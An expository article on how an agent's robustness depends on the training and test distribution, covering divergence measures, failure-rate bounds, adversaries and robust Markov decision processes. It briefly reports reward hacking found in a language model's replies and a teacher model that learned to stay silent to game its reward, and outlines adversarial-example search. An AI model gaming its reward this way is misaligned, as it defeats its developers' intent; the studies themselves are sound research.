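# How an agent's robustness depends on the distribution it is trained and tested on

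## What does it mean to call an agent robust, and relative to what?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its environment, acts on it, observes the result and acts again. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that book flights through a website. Researchers call an agent robust if it still works acceptably when something in its environment goes wrong or differs from what its designers expected.

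Every agent copes with some conditions and fails under others, so calling an agent robust has no definite meaning until someone states the conditions. Researchers usually state them as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each thing that can happen. The nominal distribution is the one designers train the agent on and state their guarantees around. Real conditions can differ from it, and according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy learned in an ideal, nominal environment might fail catastrophically after small changes in the task or under hostile interference.

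### Policies, returns and the Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial, error and reward, and the standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines this process by five parts. The first two are a set of states (for a delivery robot, say, its position and battery charge) and a set of actions. A transition kernel gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

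A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action from what it has observed. It may be random: "left with probability 0.7, otherwise right" is a policy. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, with discounting if there is any. Since chance enters at every step, the same policy earns different returns on different runs, and theorists mostly work with the average. For a policy $\pi$ starting in state $s$, that average is

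$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

That average depends on the transition kernel, so changing the kernel changes $V^{\pi}$ even if the policy stays the same. There can also be a distribution over whole environments. For example, the robot's building might be drawn at random from many buildings, each with its own kernel.

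### Three claims behind one word

Suppose the robot has to bring a parcel to the next floor. It can take a ramp, which yields a return of 100 if the surface is dry and 0 if the robot slips, or a lift, which is slower and always yields 95. If the chance of slipping is $p$, the ramp yields $100(1-p)$ on average. The two policies break even at a 5% chance of slipping, so the ramp is better at 1%, where it averages 99, and the lift is better at 10%, where the ramp averages 90.

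People who call one of these policies robust may have any of three claims in mind.

One standard is **good average return under a distribution D**, which is what ordinary reinforcement learning aims for. If the robot slips 1% of the time under D, the ramp's average return is four points higher, so the robot's owner can accept the occasional lost parcel.

**Low tail probability under D.** The tail probability is the chance of a rare and very harmful outcome under a named distribution. Suppose that a slipping robot sometimes rolls back onto a person. Scoring a slip as zero, as in the example, then badly understates the harm, and the owner may prefer to cap the probability of a slip directly, say at one trip in a thousand. The ramp fails that test because the robot slips on 1% of trips, even though the ramp has the better average. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*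 considers an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. It writes the probability to be estimated as $\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}(C(M(x)))$, where $x$ is a project description drawn from D, $M(x)$ is the action that the assistant suggests, and $C$ is a detector that flags catastrophic actions. This probability is undefined until D is specified.

How low a failure rate needs to be depends on how often the agent acts. If an agent slips on 1% of trips, the chance of at least one slip in 100 trips is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, similarly argue that even rare worst-case behaviours will occur in language models because people query them billions of times a day. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep safety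 out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look respectable in an average.

**Acceptable return under every member of a set of distributions.** Here the owner does not claim to know the slip probability, only that it lies somewhere in a range. Chen and colleagues define the value of a policy in this setting as the lowest expected return it gets under any transition kernel in the set (the "uncertainty set"). As a formula, the claim is

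$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[R(\pi,x)\right]\;\ge\;c,$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set, $R(\pi,x)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ when $x$ happens, and $c$ is whatever return counts as acceptable. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes robust training in the same terms, as a search for the policy with the highest return under the worst disturbance in a given collection.

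If the slip probability can lie anywhere from 0 to 10%, the ramp guarantees 90 and the lift 95. If it can lie anywhere from 0 to 4%, the ramp guarantees 96, and the cautious choice is now the ramp. (The minimum runs over distributions and not over single outcomes. The ramp's worst single outcome is 0 in both cases, but its guaranteed *average* is 90 or 96. To bring the guarantee down to 0, the set would have to contain a distribution under which the robot always slips.)

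*Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary of the agent, and favors methods that take the expected return over the set instead. If every slip probability from 0 to 10% is equally likely, the average slip probability is 5% and the ramp ties with the lift at 95. This approach is less pessimistic, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee and returns to a claim about an average, now under a wider distribution whose weights somebody had to choose. An owner who has no idea how often the ramp is wet has no obvious justification for equal weights either.

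So neither policy is robust in itself. The lift looks safe only because the example contains no power cuts. If the lift fails on one day in ten and yields 0 on those days, its average drops to 85.5, and the ramp does better even with a 10% slip rate.

Real agents show the same reversal. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as agents on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. It ran each task with clean inputs, and then again with one input damaged by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making information false. The damaged input was the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work from banking, consulting and corporate law, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score, 88.0, but fell to 47.0 on the damaged tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6. Which is the better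 agent therefore depends on how often inputs arrive damaged. With 25 tasks per benchmark, the exact ranking is unreliable, but the small sample is unlikely to explain a fall of 41 points.

The same results show that an agent can be more robust by a relative measure and still perform worse under disturbance. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss of the ten, 2.5%, going from 40.0 to 39.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest, 46.6%. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scored eight points higher on the damaged tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also use a relative measure, the success rate under disturbance divided by the undisturbed success rate, capped at 1. Such a ratio measures how steady an agent is, and a steady agent can still be mediocre. In the robot's case, if slips go from 1% to 4%, the ramp scores $96/99\approx0.97$ and the lift a perfect 1, but the ramp still earns more.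 The ranking also changes between environments. On Toolathlon, the other benchmark, which tests tool use across software applications, Kimi-K3 lost 28.1% and ranked in the middle.

### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

If robustness is relative to a distribution, it helps to measure how much one distribution differs from another. Here $P$ is the nominal distribution (99% dry, 1% slip), and $Q$ is the distribution the robot meets in use (90% dry, 10% slip).

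The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with nonzero probability. Here, $P$ and $Q$ have the same support, which contains both outcomes.

The density ratio says how many times more likely an event is under $Q$ than under $P$:

$$w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

The ratio is $0.10/0.01=10$ for a slip and $0.90/0.99\approx0.91$ for a dry trip. It has a separate value for each event, while each of the remaining measures gives a single number for the whole comparison.

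Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. When there are finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,\lvert P(A)-Q(A)\rvert=\tfrac12\sum_x\lvert P(x)-Q(x)\rvert.$$

Here that is $\tfrac12(0.09+0.09)=0.09$. It always lies between 0 (identical distributions) and 1 (no overlap at all).

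The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with the average taken under $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

For the robot, this is $0.90\ln(0.90/0.99)+0.10\ln(10)\approx-0.086+0.230=0.144$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.071. Because the order matters, mathematicians call this a "divergence" rather than a "distance".

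A third measure, the chi-square divergence $\sum_x (Q(x)-P(x))^2/P(x)$, weights rare events even more heavily and equals 0.818 here. Chen and colleagues note that the three measures always satisfy $2\,\mathrm{TV}^2\le\mathrm{KL}\le\chi^2$, which in this case is $0.016\le0.144\le0.818$.

Which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure. On a much worse ramp, the robot might slip 41% of the time in training and 50% in use. The total variation distance is again 0.09, but the density ratio for a slip is only about 1.2, and the KL divergence is about 0.016, roughly a ninth of its earlier value. Total variation measures how much probability has moved, while KL and chi-square also depend on how rare the event was in training. They are therefore larger for the earlier change from 1% to 10%, which made slips ten times as frequent.

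The measures disagree most when the supports differ, meaning that one distribution gives positive probability to an event that the other rules out. Suppose the designers trained the robot in a simulator where ramps are never wet, so that $P$ gives a slip probability 0, while $Q$ still gives it 10%. The total variation distance is 0.10, barely more than before. But the density ratio for a slip would require dividing by zero, and the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is infinite. An infinite value is sensible in one respect, because the robot will never encounter a slip to learn from in the simulator, however long it trains.

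### Bad luck, a changed environment and an opponent

A robot that lands at the foot of the ramp may have got there in one of three ways. The first is that the slip probability really was 1% and this trip was unlucky. In that case, the distribution $P$ was correct, and the average and the tail probability under $P$ already accounted for such trips.

Suppose instead that winter has come and the probability is now 10%. This is distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution used in training or testing and the one met in use. The old figures are still correct for $P$, but the robot no longer works under $P$. Shift also undermines claims about rare outcomes. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* aims to estimate probabilities too small to find by random sampling, under an input distribution that the researcher has to specify formally. Part of its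 stated motivation is that a shift can make bad worst-case behaviour much more likely.

The third possibility is that somebody wets the ramp whenever the robot heads for it. The slip is then an adversarial event, one selected because it harms the agent. No fixed slip probability describes it, because what happens depends on the robot's own policy. A robot that always takes the ramp slips every time, while one that always takes the lift never encounters a wet ramp, so its records would show no sign of an adversary.

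*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test environments from DeepMind, treats distributional shift and robustness to adversaries as separate problems, with a separate environment for each. In both environments, the reward the agent sees is exactly what the designers want it to maximize, so a badly specified reward can't explain a failure. In the distributional shift environment, "lava world", the agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge and is then tested with the bridge one cell further up or down. The designers deliberately trained it on only one version. They point out that training on many variants would have put the test within the training distribution and made it much less demanding.

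In the "friend or foe" environment, the agent chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the first room, the reward is placed at random. In the second, a friend predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In the third, a foe makes the same prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to pick. An agent that settles on one box does very well with the friend but very badly with the foe, against whom it does best by choosing at random. Choosing at random doesn't help in the lava world, where nothing predicts the agent's moves.

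An opponent can sometimes be treated as a distribution. Alignment Research Center suggests modeling a red team (people who search for inputs that make a system fail) as a process that produces inputs with certain probabilities. Such a process is a distribution, so one can ask how likely it is to produce an input that causes a catastrophe. The answer applies to that red team and its methods, but users who search after release with more resources draw from a different distribution.

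## How much does a guarantee on one distribution say about another?

Suppose a developer has tested an agent enough to know that it fails with probability one in a million under the nominal distribution $P$. After release, the agent meets events from another distribution, $Q$. Its failure rate under $Q$ has an upper bound that depends on how far $Q$ is from $P$, and that bound depends heavily on which measure of distance the developer can guarantee a limit on.

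For a fixed policy, let $F$ be the set of events on which it fails, with $P(F)=10^{-6}$. An event can be a single input or a whole episode.

### Bounds from the three measures

The density ratio $w(x)$ gives the simplest bound. Write $Q(x)$ as $w(x)P(x)$, then replace every ratio by the largest one:

$$Q(F)=\sum_{x\in F}w(x)\,P(x)\;\le\; w_{\max}\,P(F).$$

If an agent fails one time in a million under $P$, and no event is more than 1,000 times likelier under $Q$ than under $P$, its failure rate under $Q$ is at most one in 1,000. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) calls this bound trivial and derives sharper ones from how the ratio of the two probabilities varies across outcomes. The bound can't be improved if only the ratio's maximum is known, because $Q$ might make every failure exactly 1,000 times likelier and everything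 else slightly less likely.

One agent design, the quantilizer, uses this inequality as a safety measure. It ranks human demonstrations by reward and imitates a random one from the top fraction $q$, so it takes no action more than $1/q$ times as often as the demonstrators did. With $q=0.1$, if the demonstrators took a harmful action one time in a million, the quantilizer takes it at most one time in 100,000. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested trained approximations of quantilizers in three simulated control tasks and games. The guarantee does not strictly apply to these approximations. They did better than agents that maximized a flawed reward in all three settings, but somewhat worse than plain imitation in two.

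Total variation distance, as the largest gap in probability for any event, bounds the difference between the two failure rates instead of their ratio:

$$\lvert Q(F)-P(F)\rvert\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

A distance of 0.01 therefore allows a failure rate of 1.0001%, ten thousand times the tested rate. The same distance matters much less for average returns. If a quantity always lies between 0 and $B$, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most $B\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) uses this bound to carry guarantees from one policy to another. In the delivery robot's ramp example, returns ran from 0 to 100 and the distance was 0.09, so the average's nine-point fall was the most this bound allows.

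The KL bound takes one more step. Sort all events into two bins, failures and everything else. Merging events never increases the divergence (mathematicians call this the data processing inequality), so with $p=P(F)$ and $q=Q(F)$,

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P).$$

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the same reduction to two outcomes to calculate how much wider a model's prediction ranges must be to stay valid under a shift of a given size. For $p=10^{-6}$ and $q=0.01$, the left side is $0.092-0.010=0.082$, so a shift of about 0.08 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) can raise the failure rate from one in a million to 1%. If failure is certain, $q=1$ and the left side becomes $\ln(1/p)\approx13.8$ nats. As Dupuis and colleagues point out, this is the divergence from $P$ to $P$ conditioned on the failure,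 and beyond it the KL divergence no longer bounds the failure rate.

The smallest shifts that can turn a one-in-a-million failure into something more common are these:

| Failure rate under $Q$ | Largest density ratio | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
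| Certain | 1,000,000 | 1 | 13.8 |

All of these are worst cases, in which the entire shift goes toward making failures more likely. When the robot's slips rose from 1% to 10% in winter, the shift was 0.144 nats. A shift of the same size concentrated entirely on a one-in-a-million failure would raise its probability to about 1.7%. An ordinary change of season isn't concentrated in this way, but a developer who knows only the KL divergence can't rule out a shift that is.

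### Failures that the nominal distribution rules out

If all the failures lie outside the support of $P$, then $P(F)=0$, and testing under $P$ will never find one. The failure rate under $Q$ can be as high as the probability $Q$ assigns outside that support, as it was for the robot trained only on dry ramps. Total variation still caps the rate, but the cap comes entirely from the assumed distance between $P$ and $Q$, not from the clean test record.

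A finite KL divergence does exclude such failures, since they would make it infinite. For this reason, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prefer KL to total variation for keeping a trained agent close to a trusted policy. Someone who controls the agent can enforce a limit on KL for its actions, but nobody can enforce one on changes in the environment, such as the weather, or confirm it by drawing more samples from $P$.

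Limiting the KL divergence between one policy and a second, and between the second and a third, also does not necessarily limit it between the first and the third. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a trusted policy never takes some action, an imitation of it takes the action with a tiny probability, and the final agent copies the imitation exactly. The trusted policy's divergence from the imitation is small and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite because the agent can take an action that the trusted policy never takes. A developer who certifies an agent against a model of the world, and the model against the world, has to check the direction of each divergence before combining the two guarantees.

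### How far rates have moved in practice

Measured shifts are usually milder than the worst cases, but large enough to matter. Cauchois and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy still fell below the published figures, by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet, and error rates rose by 50–100%.

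In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking (gaming the training signal), which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2, a factor of 21. Changes in what users wrote explain little of this error. With a perfect copy of the production environment, including its tools, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

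Knowing the density ratio can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Available Guardrails* (2026) certifies systems that answer only when they are confident enough. One of its experiments used CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. Requests outside the assistant's scope made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool. When they rose to 30%, the share of answers that were right fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data by the exact density ratio raised it to 93.5%, though the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting fails if the distribution of requests stays the same but the right answers change, because the density ratio of the inputs is then 1 everywhere and doesn't show the change.

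### Small shifts over a long episode

An agent may take hundreds of steps in an episode, and the environment can depart a little from the nominal one at each of them. Suppose that from every state, whatever the agent does, the next-state distributions in training and in use are at most 0.01 apart in total variation. Run both environments side by side from the same starting state, and link their random draws so that the two runs agree as often as possible. While they still agree, they part at the next step with probability at most 0.01. They therefore agree for 100 steps with probability at least $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, and the trajectories differ with probability at most

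$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the corresponding result for the distribution over states and show that it can't be improved in general. In one version of their example environment, the agent never leaves a state where it collects a reward of 1 per step. In the other version, it has a small probability at each step of moving from that state to one that gives no reward and has no exit. If that probability is 1%, the agent has left the rewarding state by step 100 in 63% of runs.

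A cruder method adds the distances. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the total by the number of steps times the error per step, capped at 1. For an error of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 1, which gives no information. Lobel and Parr find the same flaw in the classic simulation lemma, a standard bound on how much a policy's value changes when the environment does. Its proof allows an additional 1% of the probability to be wrong at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy's value can exceed 100. The classic lemma allows an error of 99 in that value, and Lobel and Parr's version allows 49.7.

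Density ratios multiply across steps, because the probability of a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of its steps. A ratio of at most 1.1 per step allows a ratio of $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$ over 100 steps, enough to raise a failure probability from one in a million to 1.4%. This bound can still be more useful than one based on total variation distance. A per-step ratio of 1.1 is compatible with a total variation distance of 0.09 per step, and after 100 such steps the two distributions over trajectories may hardly overlap. The total variation bound on the failure probability is then close to 1, while the density ratio bound is still below 1.4%.

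The KL divergence over a whole trajectory is the sum of the per-step divergences, averaged over the trajectories that the agent follows. At 0.01 nats per step, the total after 100 steps is 1 nat, which can raise the probability of a failure from one in a million to about 9.5%.

Cohen and colleagues measured what an agent can do with such a budget. In their experiment the policy changed and the environment did not, but the arithmetic is the same. They trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarded it for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded, and limited its divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Ten nats is enough to make a behavior certain when its original probability was one in 22,000. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence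 came from the first few silences. After those, the original model also gave more silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. Making conversations longer with the same total budget did not weaken the effect, so they advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

### Who chooses last

These bounds hold for every $Q$ within the stated distance, however $Q$ arose. Without a limit on distance, what a low failure rate guarantees depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model is just a distribution over inputs. If the attacker commits to that distribution first, the defender can collect samples from it, train on them and measure the failure rate.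 A rate of one in a million then means one failure per million attacks, however strange the inputs look.

An adaptive attacker moves second, after studying the finished policy. Let $A$ be the set of events that the attacker has the power to bring about. The two cases are

$$\text{distribution fixed first: } Q(F),\qquad\text{event chosen last: } \max_{x\in A}\mathbf{1}[x\in F],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x\in F]$ is 1 if $x$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The second expression contains no probabilities. It equals 1 as soon as $A$ contains a single failure, and the attacker then only has to find it.

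How hard it is to find a failure depends on the search method. The crudest is to submit ordinary inputs until one fails, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If one input in a million fails, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in 1,000 random tries, 63% in a million and 95% in three million. Picking the worst of $N$ random draws makes no event more than $N$ times as likely as it is in a single draw, so a budget of $N$ tries limits the density ratio between the attacker's distribution and the original one to at most $N$. A service that bans users after a few suspicious attempts keeps $N$ small.

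Some theorists assume such a limit on the attacker. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) and *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) let an opponent choose a new distribution in every round after seeing everything so far, as long as its density is at most $1/\sigma$ times that of a fixed base distribution. With $\sigma=0.001$, a failure that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution has at most a one-in-1,000 chance in each round, whatever the opponent has seen, and at most a 10% chance over 100 rounds. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can type an exact string into a chatbot.

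The set $A$ may also be larger than the defender assumed. Gilmer and colleagues examined the best defense then available on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defense was designed to withstand small changes to each pixel. Drawing a line across the image at a random position and angle leaves the digit readable, but it caused an error after a median of six tries.

An attacker who can examine a model's internals can find errors far more easily than by random sampling. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. It made no errors on 20 million random points. They then found errors by repeatedly moving a point along the surface of its sphere in the direction that most increased the network's loss. Every point in that search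 lay within the support of the training distribution. On average, a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 from the nearest error they found, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

For these spheres, they also proved that any model with error rate $\mu$ in $n$ dimensions has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the limit on how far, on average, an attacker has to move a point to reach an error. The theorem is about spheres, and the search found no errors when the researchers trained the network in fewer than 100 dimensions.

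## How is an agent trained against the worst distribution near a chosen one?

A developer can use these distances to train an agent as well as to check a finished one. The general method is distributionally robust optimization. The developer picks a nominal distribution, a distance measure and a radius, and the uncertainty set contains every distribution within that radius of the nominal one. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the training distribution. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, by Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, describes distributionally robust training, which instead minimizes the highest average error under any distribution in the set.

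### The robust Markov decision process

An agent takes many steps, and the probabilities can be wrong at each of them. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 how to handle this, although Satia and Lave had studied the problem as early as 1973. In a robust Markov decision process, the designers know the states, actions and rewards, but know only that the transition kernel lies somewhere in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the objective as

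$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$. The minimum is the average return that a policy guarantees, and training looks for the policy with the highest guarantee. Researchers usually describe the minimum as the move of an adversary that sees the policy and then chooses the dynamics.

Comparing every policy with every kernel would take far too long. The robust Bellman equation splits the problem into single steps:

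$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

Here $V(s)$ is the best expected return that the agent can guarantee from state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. The sum is the average value of the next state if its probabilities are $p$. The inner minimum uses the least favorable $p$ in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, the set of distributions allowed after action $a$ in state $s$, and the outer maximum uses the best action. Without the inner minimum, this would be the ordinary Bellman equation, which most reinforcement learning algorithms try to solve.

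Since $V$ appears on both sides, the equation is usually solved by robust value iteration, which starts with a guess, such as zero for every state. It computes the right-hand side for every state using that guess, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats until the numbers hardly change. Grand-Clément shows that each such sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. The agent then takes the maximizing action in each state. If the final values are off by at most $\varepsilon$, its guaranteed return is at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ below the best possible. That bound is $198\,\varepsilon$ for this discount factor, so the values have to be quite accurate.

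### The delivery robot under different measures

The delivery robot chooses once between the ramp and the lift, so only the inner minimum matters, which is each option's lowest average return across the distributions near the nominal one. Under the nominal distribution, the robot slips on 1% of ramp trips and the ramp's average return is 99. We assume the designers know the lift's return of 95 exactly.

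Suppose first that the uncertainty set contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.05. The adversary then does the most harm by moving five percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the worst. On the ramp, this raises slips from 1% to 6% and lowers the average to 94, so the robot takes the lift. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the same shift from best to worst to train agents. They simulate the worst case by replacing high-valued next states with one fixed state.

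For a KL radius $\delta$, finding the worst distribution looks harder, because there is one unknown probability for each possible next state. A standard result, which Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, reduces the search to a single number $\lambda$:

$$\min_{q:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{q}[V]\;=\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\delta\Big\}.$$

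The right-hand side is called the dual. Its first term is a soft minimum of $V$. When $\lambda$ is very large, this term is close to the ordinary average, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0, it approaches the lowest value that has positive nominal probability. The second term subtracts more for a larger radius. For every $\lambda$, the expression is a lower bound on the worst-case average, and the maximum is the highest of these bounds. The only average in the formula is under the nominal distribution $p$, from which the designers can draw samples.

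The worst distribution is the nominal one with each outcome's probability multiplied by $e^{-V/\lambda}$ and then rescaled so that the total is 1. This makes low-valued outcomes more likely. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) use $\eta=1/\lambda$ as an adjustable parameter, and raising it gives bad outcomes more weight in the calculation.

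With a KL radius of about 0.059, the expression for the ramp is 80.7 at $\lambda=20$ and 86.9 at $\lambda=200$. It peaks at 94.0 near $\lambda=54$, where the first term is 97.2 and the second subtracts 3.2. Reweighting with this $\lambda$ raises the slip probability to 6%, the same as in the total variation set, and the robot again takes the lift.

At a much larger radius, $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats, the set contains a distribution under which the robot always slips. Wang, Bastian and colleagues prove that once the radius reaches $\ln(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability, robust training amounts to planning for the worst possible path. A program can do this unintentionally if it takes the lowest of $m$ sampled outcomes as the worst case. Kim and Sreenath point out that this requires a radius of $\ln m$, which for 100 samples is again 4.6 nats, 78 times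 the radius the robot's designers chose.

So far the two sets agree. Now suppose that the ramp could also collapse and injure someone, an outcome worth −1000, and that the designers give it a nominal probability of zero. A finite KL radius rules the collapse out, so the ramp's worst average in the KL set is still 94. In the total variation set, the adversary moves its five percentage points to the collapse instead of to slips:

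$$0.94\times100+0.01\times0+0.05\times(-1000)=44.$$

The choice of divergence therefore decides whether events that never occur in training count at all. A KL set cannot raise a probability of zero, but if the designers put the probability of a collapse at one in a million, it can raise that to about 0.7%, and the ramp's worst average falls to about 90. The total variation set is sensitive to the value assigned to the worst outcome on the list. If a collapse is worth −10,000, the ramp's worst average is −406. Designers who find this unreasonable can forbid the adversary to move probability outside the nominal support, which brings the figure back to 94 but rules out the collapse by assumption.

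A third kind of set limits the density ratio, so that no outcome becomes more than $1/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the chosen distribution. The lowest average return over this set equals the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance defined as the average return in the worst fraction $\beta$ of cases. For the ramp with $\beta=1/6$, the worst sixth of trips includes every slip, so slips make up 6% of it and the average return is 94. Limiting the density ratio gives the same average, because slips can become at most six times as common. A designer who cares about bad luck under a known distribution can therefore end up solving the same problem as one who worries that the distribution is wrong.

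### Why the adversary chooses separately at each state

In the robust Bellman equation, the adversary picks the worst probabilities for each state and action independently. The equation is correct only if the uncertainty set contains every combination of these picks. Theorists call such a set (s,a)-rectangular, because a rectangle likewise contains every combination of its allowed horizontal and vertical coordinates.

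Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by splitting one enormous minimization into many small ones. Grand-Clément explains that once the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst kernel is itself an ordinary Markov decision process for the adversary, whose actions are transition probabilities and whose reward is the agent's loss. The standard algorithms for such processes can therefore find the worst kernel.

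A rectangular set can make the agent guard against situations that cannot happen. Suppose that the robot has to cross a windy yard and come back, and that the wind never changes during the trip. Each crossing yields 60 with a tailwind and 40 with a headwind, so the round trip always yields 100. A rectangular set that includes both wind directions also includes a headwind both ways, which lowers the guaranteed yield to 80. If an indoor route yields 90, the robust agent takes it, even though the yard would yield 100.

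A rectangular adversary can also use its full radius at every step. On a delivery with 20 ramps, a robot with the nominal slip rate crosses all of them without slipping 82% of the time. If every ramp has the worst-case slip rate of 6%, that falls to 29%. The designers may have meant the radius to cover one unusually wet ramp, but the adversary can apply it to all 20.

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, removes some of this caution. The adversary still chooses separately at each state, but chooses jointly for all the actions there. For example, the robot may be in a room with two doors, one of which is jammed. An (s,a)-rectangular set that includes "left jammed" and "right jammed" must also include both jammed at once, so the robot has no guaranteed chance of getting through. An s-rectangular set can require that exactly one door is jammed, and the robot then gets through half the time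 by choosing at random. Grand-Clément shows that optimal policies may need to randomize in s-rectangular problems, whereas (s,a)-rectangular problems always have an optimal deterministic policy.

Without any such condition, even evaluating one fixed policy is strongly NP-hard, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) states that, as a result, no algorithm can compute the worst-case value to high precision in a reasonable time on every problem unless P equals NP.

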